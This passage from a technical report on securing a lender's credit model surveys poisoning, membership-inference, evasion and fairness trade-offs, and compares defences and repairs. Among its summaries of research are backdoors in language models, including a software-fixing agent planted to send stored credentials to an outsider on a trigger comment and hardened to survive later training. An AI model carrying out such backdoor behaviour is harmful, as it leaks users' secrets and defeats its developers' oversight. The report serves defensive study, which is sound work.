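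A lender considering a fairness constraint should therefore measure exposure by subgroup before and after applying it, on its own type of model. It should also repeat the evasion test, because Duddu and colleagues cite separate work in which fairness constraints moved training records closer to the decision boundary and made evasion easier.

### When poisoning spoils the test

A compromise can also make the assessor's measurements unreliable. A backdoor that discriminates only when triggered can pass an ordinary fairness audit. Poisoned text can make a membership test give the wrong answer, as Mangaokar and colleagues demonstrated with language models in June 2025.

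They first had to decide what counts as training on a text, because a model may have seen a close variant and not the text itself. Under one of their four definitions, a text is a member if some training document shares a run of seven tokens with it. An attacker can exploit the difference between such a definition and what the test detects. If a training document shares a seven-token run with the target but little else, the test can report "not a member" even though the target meets the definition. The test can also wrongly report "member" when no training document shares such a run, but one affects the model much as the target would.

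Mangaokar and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 6.9 billion weights on about 100,000 ordinary passages and 500 passages of interest. They altered one document for each member they wanted to hide and ten for each non-member they wanted to implicate. Under the seven-token definition, the most accurate of five tests had an AUC of 0.647 on clean data from a privacy benchmark and 0.089 after poisoning, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Someone who knew every target was poisoned could reverse the answers, but an auditor would not know that.

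They also proved that a test that better separates members from non-members on clean data can be easier to reverse by poisoning. Subtracting the average score of non-members from that of members gives one difference on clean data and another on poisoned data. These two differences add up to at most δ*, which measures how imperfectly the attacker's documents imitate the effect of real ones. If the imitation is perfect, δ* is zero, and a test that scores members 0.2 higher than non-members on average on clean data must score them at least 0.2 lower on poisoned data. The experiments mostly fit this pattern.

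Pooling the results didn't help. *Dataset inference* combines several tests over many texts and reports a p-value, where a low value is evidence that the developer trained on them. On clean data, the p-value was 0.007 for members (texts used in training) and 0.952 for non-members. Poisoning reversed the results, giving 0.999 for members and less than 0.001 for non-members.

The study covered only fine-tuning, and the tests were already weak. Some were also harder to manipulate. One test's AUC fell only from 0.542 to 0.502 under a definition based on the number of edits between two texts. Membership tests can also be misleading without an attacker. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (2022) argues that they tend to label non-members as members when similar records are in the training data, and that they are more reliable for groups of similar records than for single records.

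In a copyright dispute, a positive test for whether a model trained on a work is weak evidence by itself. Mangaokar and colleagues describe a disgruntled author who plants text online that makes an honest developer's model appear to have trained on his novels. Poisoning could also hide real copying. A false negative can harm an honest developer too, if a fairness audit wrongly finds that its model did not learn from minority records. Where the developer kept a signed copy of the training data, a court or auditor should search that first and use the test result only to guide further investigation.

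In the lender's privacy audit, the assessor knows which invented records went into a test model and can use them to check that a test works in general, but not that it works for a person whom an attacker chose to hide. Running several tests still helps, because *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (2025) found that different attacks identify different members. But agreement between the tests isn't proof, because the same poisoned documents misled all five tests in the 2025 experiments.

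### Where the harms offset one another

Some evidence goes against the idea that the harms make one another worse. According to Duddu and colleagues, overfitting, supposedly a common cause of harm, makes a model harder to copy by querying it, because the copy learns from worse answers. Overfitting also seems to make the overall make-up of the training data harder to infer, though nobody has explained why.

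Fairness can also protect privacy. A model whose outputs differ less between groups gives an attacker less information for guessing someone's race or gender. Duddu and colleagues cite a proof and experiments that support this for models that satisfy statistical parity, although another team inferred such details from fair models when the attacker knew exactly how the developer had enforced fairness. The same constraint can therefore make it easier to learn that someone is in the data but harder to learn their ethnicity.

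Differential privacy reduces membership inference, but several studies in the survey found that it made evasion easier, and one found that suitable settings could avoid this. Suleymanov and colleagues also warn against treating better fairness scores as an offsetting benefit. The scores often improved under differential privacy because accuracy had fallen for several subgroups at once, which narrowed the gap between subgroups without helping anyone.

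### Testing all three harms on one model

None of the works discussed so far measured fairness, evasion and privacy together on the same compromised model. The poisoning studies by Solans, Mehra, Tramèr and their colleagues each focused on one of the three harms. Chang and Shokri, and Suleymanov and colleagues, studied fairness and privacy in clean models, while Duddu and colleagues surveyed pairs of one defence and one risk.

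The lender can do this itself if its model is small. It needs four versions of the model, covering each combination of training data (with or without the supplier's file) and starting weights (suspect or trusted). If it trains each version 17 times on different random halves of the remaining loans, the models can serve as one another's shadow models. At two minutes a run, the 68 runs take a little over two hours. The assessor then measures the approval gap, the smallest change that reverses a decision, and the membership test's true-positive rate on every model, and calculates a separate interaction for each harm.

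Averages can still hide a concentration of harm in the same people. Suppose that among 10,000 borrowers, the suspect model wrongly refuses 1,000 and a membership test identifies 1,000. If the two harms were unrelated, about 100 people would suffer both. An overlap of 400 would be a serious finding even if the interaction were zero, as long as the clean model's overlap was much smaller.

The table grades the evidence for each link. "Strong" means several teams found the link, or one team supported it with both proof and experiments. "Moderate" means one substantial study supports the link, or good studies disagree. "Weak" means the evidence is only correlational or depends heavily on how the link was measured.

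| Link | Kind of claim | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned records expose other people's membership | Compromise causes a harm | Proof for a simple classifier, and experiments on photographs and tables | Strong |
| Altering a model makes evasion easier | Compromise causes a harm | Several teams' experiments, nearly all on images | Strong for images |
| Small groups are easier to identify | Unequal harm | A controlled experiment on one class, and Suleymanov and colleagues on six datasets | Strong, in clean models |
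| Fairness constraints expose small subgroups | Knock-on effect of a remedy | Chang and Shokri found it in trees and neural networks; later results vary by model | Moderate, in clean models |
| Poisoning makes membership tests wrong | Spoiled measurement | Mangaokar and colleagues, with five tests on fine-tuned language models | Moderate |
| Altering the input and the model does more than the sum | Interaction | One 2019 study, and the answer may depend on the scale | Weak |
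| Overfitting and memorisation drive all three harms | Common cause | Correlations collected by Duddu and colleagues | Weak |
| Poisoning adds most to the exposure of people already at risk | Interaction | The 2022 photograph experiments found the opposite | Evidence against |
| Unfairness, evasion and leakage reinforce one another in one compromised model | Interaction | No joint measurement in the works above | Untested |

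## Choosing defences that do not create a new weakness

Researchers usually design a defence against one harm and test it against that harm alone. A lender that retrains its model with the best-scoring defence for each harm it has found can therefore end up with a model that leaks more private information, or serves a small group worse, than the old one.

Even the intended benefit of a defence comes with a drawback. In *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024) applied one defence at a time to two image classifiers, one that predicts whether a face belongs to someone under 30 and one that identifies types of clothing.

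| Defence | What it should improve | Faces: change | Faces: accuracy | Clothing: change | Clothing: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 80.3% | – | 91.0% |
| Adversarial training | Correct answers on adversarial examples | 0% → 37.4% | 73.4% | 8.0% → 76.6% | 86.9% |
| Differential privacy | ε (lower is stronger) | No limit → 2.89 | 74.1% | No limit → 1.36 | 86.8% |
| Fairness penalty during training | Equalised odds difference | 28.1 → 10.9 points | 76.9% | Not tested | Not tested |
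| Pruning (deleting weights that a backdoor seems to use) | Backdoor success | 100% → 8.6% | 65.4% | 100% → 66.4% | 86.5% |

The defences reduce average accuracy on face images by between 3 and 15 points. These averages don't show which people receive the extra wrong decisions, or how each defence affects the harms it does not target.

### Adversarial training

For each training record, adversarial training searches for the slightly altered version that the model handles worst, then trains the model on that version with the correct answer. The model has to be right about the record and about inputs close to it. Each record therefore affects how the model treats a range of similar inputs, which can make it easier to detect that the record was in the training data. Song and colleagues reported higher membership leakage from adversarially trained models in 2019, and the 2023 survey by Duddu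 and colleagues uses this as its first example of a defence that raises another risk.

More recent evidence from tabular data shows a smaller increase in leakage, but for a different attack. Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025), in *AMULET*, tested whether adversarial training makes it easier to infer someone's race or sex from a model of US census data. They measured the attack's balanced accuracy, which averages its success rates for each group, so guessing scores 50%. With adversarial training, accuracy rose from 58.6% to 60.3% for race and from 65.1% to 66.8% for sex, increases they consider negligible. These results do not show how much membership leakage would rise on the same data.

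In the census test, the adversarially trained model was right 80.0% of the time under attack, compared with 22.7% for the ordinary model. Its accuracy on unaltered records was also slightly higher, at 83.4% compared with 82.0%. The lender's data look more like census records than photographs, so the lender may avoid the loss of accuracy shown in the table above.

Adversarial training can also make a model easier to copy. When an attacker trained a copy of the census model by querying it, the copy gave the same answers as the original about 95% of the time when the defence was weak and 98% when it was strong. A dishonest broker can use a good copy to test thousands of altered forms without querying the lender's model.

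The effect of adversarial training on fairness depends on the data. The 2024 paper by Duddu and colleagues surveys work in which it widened the gaps between groups when some had few records. The paper also describes a direct conflict between adversarial training, which pushes the decision boundary away from the training records, and fairness constraints, which pull it closer. Adversarial training suppresses some backdoors planted through poisoning, but the 2019 skin-lesion attack, which altered the input and the model together, remained mostly effective against it.

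### Removing unusual records

A filter that deletes outliers, the records least like the rest, should remove some poison, but it will also remove genuine records that are unusual. Suppose the lender deletes the 1,000 most unusual of its 50,000 loans, and 400 of them belong to the smaller group. That group loses 5% of its 8,000 records, while the larger group loses 1.4% of its 42,000, so the model has even less evidence about the group that already had the least data.

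Some filters correct for this by adjusting each record's score for the person's group. But the correction could make it easier for a saboteur to hide false records in the smaller group, because the filter would be less strict there.

Deleting outliers doesn't reliably help privacy. In *The Privacy Onion Effect* (2022), Carlini and colleagues found that removing the records most exposed to membership inference exposes another layer of records that had been safe. This happens because a record is unusual only relative to the others. If a lender deletes three borrowers who earn more than 400,000 pounds, the data may no longer contain anyone similar to the borrower who earns 390,000. Tramèr and colleagues used the same fact in a poisoning attack, turning ordinary records into outliers by surrounding them with mislabelled copies.

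Data cleaning also does not dependably protect against poisoning. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan left it out of their experiments because earlier work had found that it was not robust. Waheed and colleagues found that deleting the records that contributed least to a model's predictions steadily lowered its accuracy and made it no harder to copy.

Filtering works better when it targets a known kind of trigger. Waheed and colleagues planted a backdoor in a three-billion-weight Llama model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, using the nonsense word "cf" as the trigger. A defence called ONION uses a language model to detect and delete words that are out of place. With 67 or more poisoned reviews, the backdoor worked at least 98% of the time without ONION and about 7% to 8% of the time with it, while accuracy fell by roughly two points. ONION removed the trigger from every test input,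 so the remaining 7% to 8% are probably ordinary mistakes. It would probably do much less against a trigger that doesn't stand out, such as natural-sounding words or a loan amount of 7,313 pounds.

For its own file, the lender should prefer to delete records it has shown to be false. It can find copies of one application with contradictory outcomes, check them against bank statements, and delete the false ones. This removes the poisoned records and leaves unusual borrowers in the data.

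### Differential privacy in a poisoned dataset

The usual way to train a neural network with differential privacy is to limit and obscure each record's contribution. At every step, the training program computes each record's gradient, shrinks any gradient longer than a set length, sums the gradients, and adds random noise to the sum before changing the weights. If the limit is 1, the program shrinks a very surprising record's gradient from length 5 to length 1, and the noise is large enough to hide whether that record was included.

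Because the guarantee applies to any dataset, it protects the neighbour even if the supplier has added eight false copies of his application. It also limits the membership test directly. Ignoring the small failure probability δ,

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate.

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, no attack can identify more than 0.27% of members when ε is 1, or 0.74% when ε is 2. With no defence, an attack using eight poisoned copies identified 59% of members in photograph data at the same false-positive rate. But the limit rises to 15% when ε is 5, and the formula gives no limit when ε is above 6.9.

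Protection against the poison itself is weaker, because a saboteur can add many records and the guarantee covers only one at a time. For k records, the factor e^ε becomes e^(kε). If one training run in 1,000 would produce a model with some unwanted behaviour without poison, then with ε at 1, a single poisoned record can raise that to at most 2.7 runs in 1,000, and five can raise it to at most 148. With seven, the limit exceeds 1,000, so the guarantee no longer restricts how often the behaviour occurs.

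In practice the protection lasted longer. Waheed and colleagues trained the film-review model with differential privacy on 67,349 reviews, some of them poisoned.

| Poisoned reviews | Backdoor success, no defence | With ε = 8 | With ε = 1 | Accuracy with ε = 8 | Accuracy with ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% | 94.4% | 90.3% |
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% | 94.2% | 90.1% |
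| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% | 94.1% | 89.5% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% | 93.8% | 88.1% |

A clean model without the defence was right 95.8% of the time. The mathematical guarantee is far too weak to explain why 67 poisons failed, although Waheed and colleagues say the results follow its pattern, and protection does fade as the number of poisons grows. Their other explanation is more convincing. Clipping and noise can mask the effect of 67 odd records, but the effects of 3,367 records that all push the weights in the same direction add up, however small each one is.

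If the lender's model behaved similarly, differential privacy would suppress eight copies of the neighbour's application or 50 forged loans for 7,313 pounds, but would do little against 2,000 invented defaults. That similarity is far from certain, because Waheed and colleagues cite conflicting results from studies of smaller models. In one study, private models were more vulnerable to poisoning than undefended ones. Another attributed the benefit to clipping alone, at values of ε too high to guarantee anything. An assessor should therefore test the defence with several amounts of poison, since a test with 67 poisoned examples would have led to the opposite conclusion from a test with 3,367.

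The same mechanism explains much of the harm to fairness. The training program cannot distinguish 67 forged records from the records of 67 honest borrowers with an unusual kind of income, and it limits the influence of both. Bagdasaryan and colleagues reported in 2019 that differentially private training serves some groups worse than others, and in 2026 Suleymanov and colleagues also saw accuracy fall for several subgroups. The survey by Duddu, Zhang and Asokan cites proofs that no classifier can be private, fair and highly accurate at once, along with methods that reduce the conflict by varying the clipping.

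Privacy protection reduces accuracy most on small tables of records. Wahdany and colleagues used five such tables, each with 748 to 5,404 records. Without privacy protection, the TabPFN model had a balanced accuracy of 76.7%. A neural network trained from scratch with clipping and noise reached 52.3% at an ε of 10, only slightly better than guessing.

Their own method, TabPATE, suits models that read a table of past cases when they answer. It works in four steps:

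1. Divide the real records among several copies of the model, called teachers.
2. Generate artificial applications from the permitted range of each field.
3. Have the teachers vote on the outcome of each one, and add noise to the count.
4. Throw away any application on which the teachers disagree too much, and give the final model the rest in place of the real records.

Each borrower can affect only one teacher's vote. At an ε of 10, balanced accuracy was 71.2%, and on German credit records the likelihood-ratio test did about as well as guessing. However, Wahdany and colleagues reported this for an attacker who had not poisoned the table, and an ε of 10 puts no useful limit on the attack's success if someone has poisoned it. An ε of 1 does, but balanced accuracy fell to 55.6%. The lender has roughly 10 to 70 times as many records as these tables, so it should be able to keep acceptable accuracy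 at a lower ε, but only a trial on its own data can show how low.

### Limiting the loss

Tramèr and colleagues tried a simpler defence in 2022 that caps each record's loss and adds no noise. If mislabelled copies have taught the lender's model that the neighbour has a 0.5% chance of repaying, his genuine record, marked "repaid", has a loss of 5.3. With a cap of 1, the training program scales that loss down to 1. This cuts the record's influence on the weights, which the poisoning attack depends on, to about a fifth of what it was.

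On the ten-class photographs, the cap of 1 weakened the targeted attack. One mislabelled copy of a picture still helped the attacker, but adding more made the attack less effective at low false-positive rates. The ordinary membership test, which uses no poison, lost only a little power because it relies on smaller differences between losses that never reach the cap, such as 0.03 and 0.2. The cap did not affect the untargeted attack, in which one party gives half of all the data the same label.

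A cap of 0.001 is far more severe. A record stays below it only if the model gives the correct answer a probability of at least 99.9%, so nearly every record ends up with the same small loss. With this cap, the ordinary test was almost reduced to guessing. Poison could still make the attack up to three times as successful, but its success rate remained very low. The drop in the models' accuracy on pictures, from 91% to 87%, seems the more serious objection. A severe cap would probably hurt rare borrowers most, because they are the hardest to predict. Differential privacy also hurts them most, but it provides a privacy guarantee that a cap does not.

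### Fairness constraints

A fairness constraint can expose small subgroups to membership inference, and poisoned training data can satisfy the constraint while the finished model still discriminates. However, the constraint may stop outsiders working out the make-up of the training data, such as the share of women in it. *Fair Finetuning Mitigates Distribution Inference Attacks* (2026) describes fine-tuning a finished model to reduce its equalised odds difference as a defence against this kind of inference, and proves a link between that difference and the attacker's advantage.

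### Secure computation hides the poison too

The lender could use *secure multiparty computation* to train a model jointly with the supplier instead of buying the supplier's file. These cryptographic protocols let several parties compute a result without showing one another their inputs.

Suppose the lender had 7 defaults last month, the supplier had 5, and they want to learn only the total. Each splits its number into two random-looking shares that add up to it when hundreds are ignored. The lender splits 7 into 93 and 14, keeps 93 and sends 14. The supplier splits 5 into 61 and 44, keeps 44 and sends 61. The lender adds 93 and 61 to get 54, and the supplier adds 14 and 44 to get 58. They reveal these two sums, which add up to 12, again ignoring hundreds.

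Neither party could read the other's number from the share it received, but the lender can subtract its own 7 from the total of 12 and learn that the supplier had 5. This does not break the protocol, which guarantees only that nobody learns more than the agreed result reveals. Anyone can see in advance how much a total reveals, but it is very hard to say how much a neural network does.

The protocol also lets each party choose the data it contributes. In the nearest-neighbour example, a supplier could follow every rule, enter the three records that turn the neighbour's application into a tie-break, and learn from one query whether the neighbour is the lender's customer. In the experiment where one party gave all its photographs the same label, an attacker who correctly identified half of the other party's records wrongly identified only 3% of non-members as members, compared with 24% without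 poisoning.

Secure computation can make poisoning harder to detect, because the lender can no longer sort the supplier's records to find contradictory copies or check a sample of loans against bank statements. The parties would have to build such checks into the protocol. They could also train with differential privacy within the protocol, which limits what the finished model reveals about any one borrower, whatever data the other party enters. Secure computation does not by itself address evasion or unfair decisions.

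### Predicting which defences conflict

Since no single defence covers every harm, the lender will want to combine several. Testing every combination is expensive, so Duddu, Zhang and Asokan proposed a quick method called Def\Con for predicting which pairs will work. It sorts defences by whether they act before, during or after training, then applies two rules:

- If both act at the same stage, they conflict when the second changes the whole model or the whole dataset, because it will overwrite the first. They are compatible if the second changes only a few records or predictions, or nothing at all.
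- If they act at different stages, they conflict only when the first relies on a weakness that the second removes.

Watermarks are the clearest example of the second rule. The lender might watermark its model by planting a harmless backdoor, so that it can prove ownership if someone steals the model. Pruning meant to remove a saboteur's backdoor can also weaken or remove the watermark. In tests, pruning cut the watermark's success rate from 100% to zero on faces and from 99.9% to 71% on clothing.

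Def\Con correctly identified whether two defences conflict in seven of eight pairs that others had already tested. On 30 new pairs, it recognised all 22 compatible pairs but only five of the eight conflicts, a balanced accuracy of 81%. Adjusting the settings removed one of the missed conflicts and raised the balanced accuracy to 86%. A simpler rule, which assumes that defences conflict only if they act at the same stage, scored 36%.

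Missed conflicts are the more serious mistakes, because a lender would go ahead and combine the defences. One of the three involved adversarial training followed by pruning, which a lender might well try if it feared both evasion and a backdoor. The share of correct answers under attack fell from 76.6% to 46.0% on clothing and from 37.4% to zero on faces. No change of settings fixed this, and the researchers suspect that the weights that store a backdoor overlap with those that resist adversarial examples.

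Def\Con counts two defences as compatible if each still achieves its own goal, regardless of any side effect on a third harm. Adversarial training could pass that check alongside another defence and still make borrowers easier to identify. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan also did not test the ten pairs in which both defences act during training. Adversarial training, differential privacy and fairness penalties all act during training and change the whole model, so Def\Con predicts that any two of them will conflict, but that prediction is untested in their work. Other researchers have combined some of these defences by redesigning the training, which takes more expertise than most lenders have.

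A larger test suggests that rules for pairs of defences are not enough. In *Landseer*, Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues (2026) surveyed 35 defences, about 30% of which had no public code from their authors. They got 11 working in a common system and ran more than 700 combinations on the ten-class photographs. The results depended on the stage at which a defence acts and on the order of defences within a stage.

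Their method for finding which defences are responsible for a change is worth copying. They compare the results of each combination that contains a given defence with those of the same combination without it. They treat a change of more than 2% as moderate and more than 5% as severe, then look for the smallest combination in which the change appears. With three defences in a fixed order, the lender would need only eight versions of its model, from no defence to all three.

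### Two priorities for the lender

In practice the lender can probably afford one defence that reshapes training, and it has to handle the other harms outside training.

Suppose a lender cares most about hiding who its customers are, because many came through a debt-advice service. It trains with differential privacy at an ε of 1, so that even a supplier who poisons the training data can identify at most 0.27% of the customers in it while wrongly flagging 0.1% of people who aren't. To resist evasion, it replaces the figure for an applicant's most heavily used card with her total card debt, which she can't change by moving debt between cards. Where the law allows, it narrows the approval gap between groups by adjusting cut-offs after training. It chooses these cut-offs using loans it kept out of training, because reusing the training records would weaken the privacy guarantee.

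This defence reduces accuracy. If accuracy fell as much as it did in the film-review experiment, the lender would make 500 to 800 more wrong decisions per 10,000 applications, and people with unusual finances would probably receive more than their share of these errors. Applicants could still manipulate other entries on the form, and a saboteur with thousands of false records could still plant a backdoor.

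If the lender worries more about brokers who coach applicants to adjust their forms, it can use adversarial training, which may reduce accuracy only slightly on tables of records, and give up the privacy guarantee. It can show outsiders only "approved" or "refused", limit how many applications each broker may submit, and delete contradictory copies of records before training. These measures reduce leakage but don't guarantee a limit on it. In the tests on small tables, poisoning still exposed members of the training set when the attacker saw only the predicted outcome. The lender would have to accept that a determined supplier might identify a particular customer.

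The choice between adversarial training and differential privacy should depend on whether the lender can do without the supplier's file. If it can, dropping the file stops the supplier from poisoning the training data, leaves much less leakage, and makes adversarial training the better choice. But the file holds 20,000 of the 50,000 loans. If it includes most of the smaller group's records, dropping it could harm that group more than differential privacy would. The lender should therefore train a model without the file and check its decisions for that group before choosing.

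## Repairing the model and deciding whether to trust it again

When an audit finds forged loans in the supplier's file, or weights that don't match their signed hash, the compromised model is still approving and refusing applicants. The order of the lender's next steps matters, because a hasty repair can destroy evidence needed for a good one.

1. Take the model out of use, or restrict it to decisions that a person checks. Staff can fall back on an older scorecard in the meantime.
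2. Preserve the evidence. Copy the weights, training file, code, library versions, random seeds and query logs, record a hash of each copy, and switch off any automatic retraining that would overwrite the originals.
3. Find the last version that the lender can still trust.
4. Choose a repair.
5. Repeat every test on the repaired model, including the ones the old model passed.
6. Decide which uses to allow, and write down why.

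The lender needs the query logs, which are easy to forget, to work out whom the model wrongly refused and whether somebody kept submitting the same neighbour's application.

The third step depends on which version each model was trained from, as well as on dates. Suppose the lender trained version 3 in January, added a new batch from the supplier in March to make version 4, and fine-tuned version 4 on its own April loans to make version 5. The March batch turns out to contain forged loans. Version 5 is compromised too, even though the April loans were genuine, because it started from version 4's weights. Version 3 is the latest version the lender could consider restoring. If all three versions started from downloaded weights whose history cannot be known, going back to version 3 gets rid of the forged loans but not the doubt about the downloaded weights.

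### Going back or retraining

Going back to an earlier version takes minutes if the lender kept a signed copy. The old version wasn't trained on data from recent borrowers, so it may be less accurate. The saboteur may also have started earlier than the lender thinks, so the lender has to run the same tests on the old version. If it also approves every loan for 7,313 pounds, the lender hasn't gone back far enough.

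Retraining here means starting again from trusted weights and fine-tuning on checked records. A run takes about two minutes for a small model, but checking the records takes far longer. At ten minutes a loan, tracing all 20,000 of the supplier's records would take over 3,300 hours, or about two years of one person's work. Most lenders would drop the whole file or check only part of it.

Retraining is the usual gold standard for removing records, but Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that it fails when some poison remains unidentified, because the new model learns the trigger from the poison left in the data. If reviewers catch only 35 of 50 forged loans, 15 remain, and some backdoors in language models have needed no more than 15 poisoned examples.

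Deleting records can even set off an attack. *Hidden Poison* (Di, Douglas and colleagues, 2023) describes an attacker who adds poison along with records that mask its effect, then asks for the masking records to be removed. In the lender's case, the supplier might send 50 loans for 7,313 pounds marked "repaid" and 50 very similar ones marked "defaulted" to cancel their effect. If the supplier later withdrew the second 50 as a "correction", the next model would have a working backdoor. The lender should therefore treat a supplier's request to delete records as a change to the training data, and test the model again afterwards.

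### Further fine-tuning

A lender that can't afford to retrain from scratch might try to remove the backdoor by training the suspect model further on clean data. This often weakens the backdoor, but recent experiments give little reason to expect it to disappear.

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, planted a backdoor in three language models that fix software. When a certain comment appeared in the code or the task description, the model issued a command that sent stored credentials to an outsider. The team then trained the models as an unsuspecting developer would, with 3,000 updates on clean examples followed by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving tasks. They also tested a hardened backdoor, which the attacker trains further before release.

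| Model size | Backdoor | Success before clean training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | Ordinary | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | Ordinary | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | Ordinary | 100% | 7% | 8% |
| 3 billion | Hardened | Not listed | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | Hardened | Not listed | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | Hardened | Not listed | 37% | 36% |

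Each figure comes from 100 triggered inputs, so differences of a few points could be chance. A second test placed the trigger as early as possible in the task. There, reinforcement learning seemed to strengthen the ordinary backdoor in the largest model, from 6% to 12%, but that could also be chance. Further fine-tuning on the same clean data did not remove the backdoor from the seven-billion-weight model either.

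A 7% success rate would be tolerable if the trigger appeared only by accident, but an attacker can try more than once. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten would have a 52% chance of succeeding at least once.

The reason some backdoors last can be put in one line. Write L for the backdoor's loss, which is low when the trigger reliably produces the bad output, θ for the weights, η for the learning rate, and g_b and g_c for the gradients of the backdoor's loss and of the loss on clean data. After one clean update,

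L(θ − η·g_c) ≈ L(θ) − η·(g_b · g_c).

Clean training erodes the backdoor only if the clean-training and backdoor gradients point in partly opposite directions, making their dot product negative. Suppose the backdoor's loss starts at 0.05, meaning the trigger works 95% of the time, and each of 3,000 clean updates raises it by 0.001. The loss ends at 3.05, and the trigger works about 5% of the time. If the attacker halves the rise per update, the trigger still works 21% of the time. The hardened backdoor starts from a lower loss, and its gradient conflicts less with clean training. The attacker needs to know what kind of task the developer will train on, but doesn't need to know the developer's data.

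*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) applies a similar idea to the choice of trigger and reports over 99% persistence through repeated fine-tuning of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models. Luo and Shu's fairness backdoor also survived two rounds of updates. These attackers all designed their backdoors to persist, but a saboteur who only adds forged loans to a file may leave something much weaker.

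The hardened backdoor also lowered task performance enough that a developer who could compare the model with the publisher's original would have noticed. On a standard set of software tasks, the clean 30-billion-weight model solved 33.7%, while the version with the hardened backdoor solved 5.3% before the developer had done anything to it. When Zhan and colleagues describe task performance as comparable, they are comparing the hardened backdoor with the ordinary one.

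Fine-tuning could also make the lender's chatbot less safe. Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning on even entirely harmless examples can weaken the safety behaviour of models trained to follow instructions, so the repaired chatbot could keep the old backdoor and refuse fewer requests.

### Machine unlearning

*Machine unlearning* is meant to remove the effect of chosen records from a trained model without full retraining. One method continues training on only the remaining records. Another, *gradient ascent*, increases the model's loss on the unwanted records. If unlearning worked, a lender could remove the effect of 50 forged loans from a large model overnight.

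Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested seven unlearning methods and found that none removed all the poison. The conditions were generous, since each method was given the complete list of poisoned records, which a real victim rarely has, and up to a tenth of the computing used for the original training.

In one experiment, poisoned photographs lowered an image classifier's overall accuracy. The original training made 100 passes through the data, so each repair made ten.

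| Repair | Accuracy, 750 poisoned pictures | Accuracy, 1,250 poisoned pictures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | 69.6% |
| Retraining without the poison | 89.2% | 89.2% |
| More training on the remaining pictures | 87.7% | 86.7% |
| SCRUB, a method that also trains against the unwanted records | 85.5% | 84.2% |
| More training of the last layers only | 71.2% | 63.8% |
| Resetting and retraining the last layers | 49.9% | 43.3% |
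| Gradient ascent | 10.0% | 10.0% |

With ten classes, random guessing would score 10%. Retraining for only four passes beat every unlearning method on the same budget. The last three repairs in the table made the model worse.

The simplest method, more training on the remaining pictures, has reasonable results in the table but typically failed against poison aimed at particular pictures. It also failed on text. When the team poisoned a small language model that judges film reviews so that it misbehaved on reviews mentioning "Disney", no method removed the effect. SCRUB did somewhat better against another kind of poison in text, faint random noise that doesn't affect accuracy but that a tester can look for afterwards. A lender can't assume that a method that works against one attack will work against another.

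The noise experiment also matters for privacy because the tester was in effect running a membership test on records the model had supposedly forgotten. Most methods reduced the test's success by less than half. Those records were designed to be easy to spot, so an ordinary borrower's deleted record would probably be harder to detect.

Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that poisoned records shift the weights further than the same number of ordinary records would, so undoing their effect takes more updates than the budget allows. They checked this on simple classifiers, where the ideal repaired model can be computed exactly.

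Later results are more mixed. In *MUBox* (2025), most methods neutralised a backdoor in a classifier of the same photographs while keeping accuracy high, with five exceptions. With 2,500 or 5,000 wrongly labelled pictures, several methods improved accuracy but left the attack's success high, so recovered accuracy is poor evidence that the poison has gone.

Unlearning has one advantage over retraining, which is that it can work from a partial list of the poisoned data. Schoepf and Foster's method uses the poison already found to locate and weaken the trigger. It lowers accuracy by an average of 1.4 points, compared with 5.7 for the method it builds on. But *Hard to Forget* (2021) describes how attackers can add poisoned records that take so much computation to remove that unlearning loses its computational advantage over retraining.

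### Choosing a repair

| Repair | Cost | Evidence of success | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Minutes, plus any accuracy lost to drift | A signature older than the tampering, and every test passed | The old version behaves in the same odd way |
| Retraining on checked data | Minutes to hours of computing per run, and up to thousands of hours of checking | Several runs with different seeds all lack the odd behaviour | The behaviour returns in any run |
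| Further fine-tuning | Less than full training, plus clean data | Known triggers and close variants do no more than on a clean model | A trigger still works some of the time |
| Unlearning | A tenth of the training cost in the 2024 tests | The model behaves like one retrained without the records | Accuracy recovers but the attack still works, or accuracy collapses |

The only convincing proof that unlearning worked is a comparison with a retrained model, and a lender that has retrained a model can use that model instead. There is no reason to use unlearning on a credit model that trains in two minutes. Fine-tuning and unlearning make sense only for models that are impractical to retrain, and only to reduce the danger while the lender looks for a replacement.

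### What a repair can undo

Withdrawing the model stops new unfair decisions at once. It also stops new evasion, since there is no longer a model to fool.

The lender can also review past decisions. Suppose the compromised model refused 3,000 people over two months. The lender runs their stored applications through the repaired model, which approves 240 of them, and staff contact those applicants to tell them. A late approval doesn't help someone who has already lost a flat or borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate, but money can make up for part of the loss. Wrong approvals are harder to reverse, because the lender has usually paid out the loan.

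A disclosed membership cannot be taken back. If a poisoned test has left the supplier 86% sure that his neighbour is a customer, he will still be 86% sure after the lender deletes the model. Retraining can add to the leak. An outsider who saved the old model's answers can compare them with the new model's, and a large change for one person suggests that the lender has removed or corrected that person's data.

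Differential privacy measures the cumulative privacy loss by adding up the ε values of successive models trained on the same person's record. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, a membership test can identify at most 0.27% of members from one model with an ε of 1, and at most 0.74% from two such models. If the first model was trained without differential privacy, training the second with it does not undo what the first has already revealed.

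The damage also spreads to anything built from the bad model. Models fine-tuned from its weights need the same treatment as the original. If the bad model produces credit scores, a fraud detector that uses them as an input needs retraining with corrected scores. A model trained to imitate the bad model's answers is suspect even if those answers look normal. In *Homeopathic Learning*, a copy of a model learned from lists of numbers that contained no German, yet it began answering some prompts in German.

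The least obvious damage is to future training data. Refused applicants produce no repayment records, so two months of unfair refusals leave a gap in the data on the smaller group. The lender should mark the period in its data and, if it can, approve a small random sample of similar applicants to fill the gap.

### Legal duties in the EU

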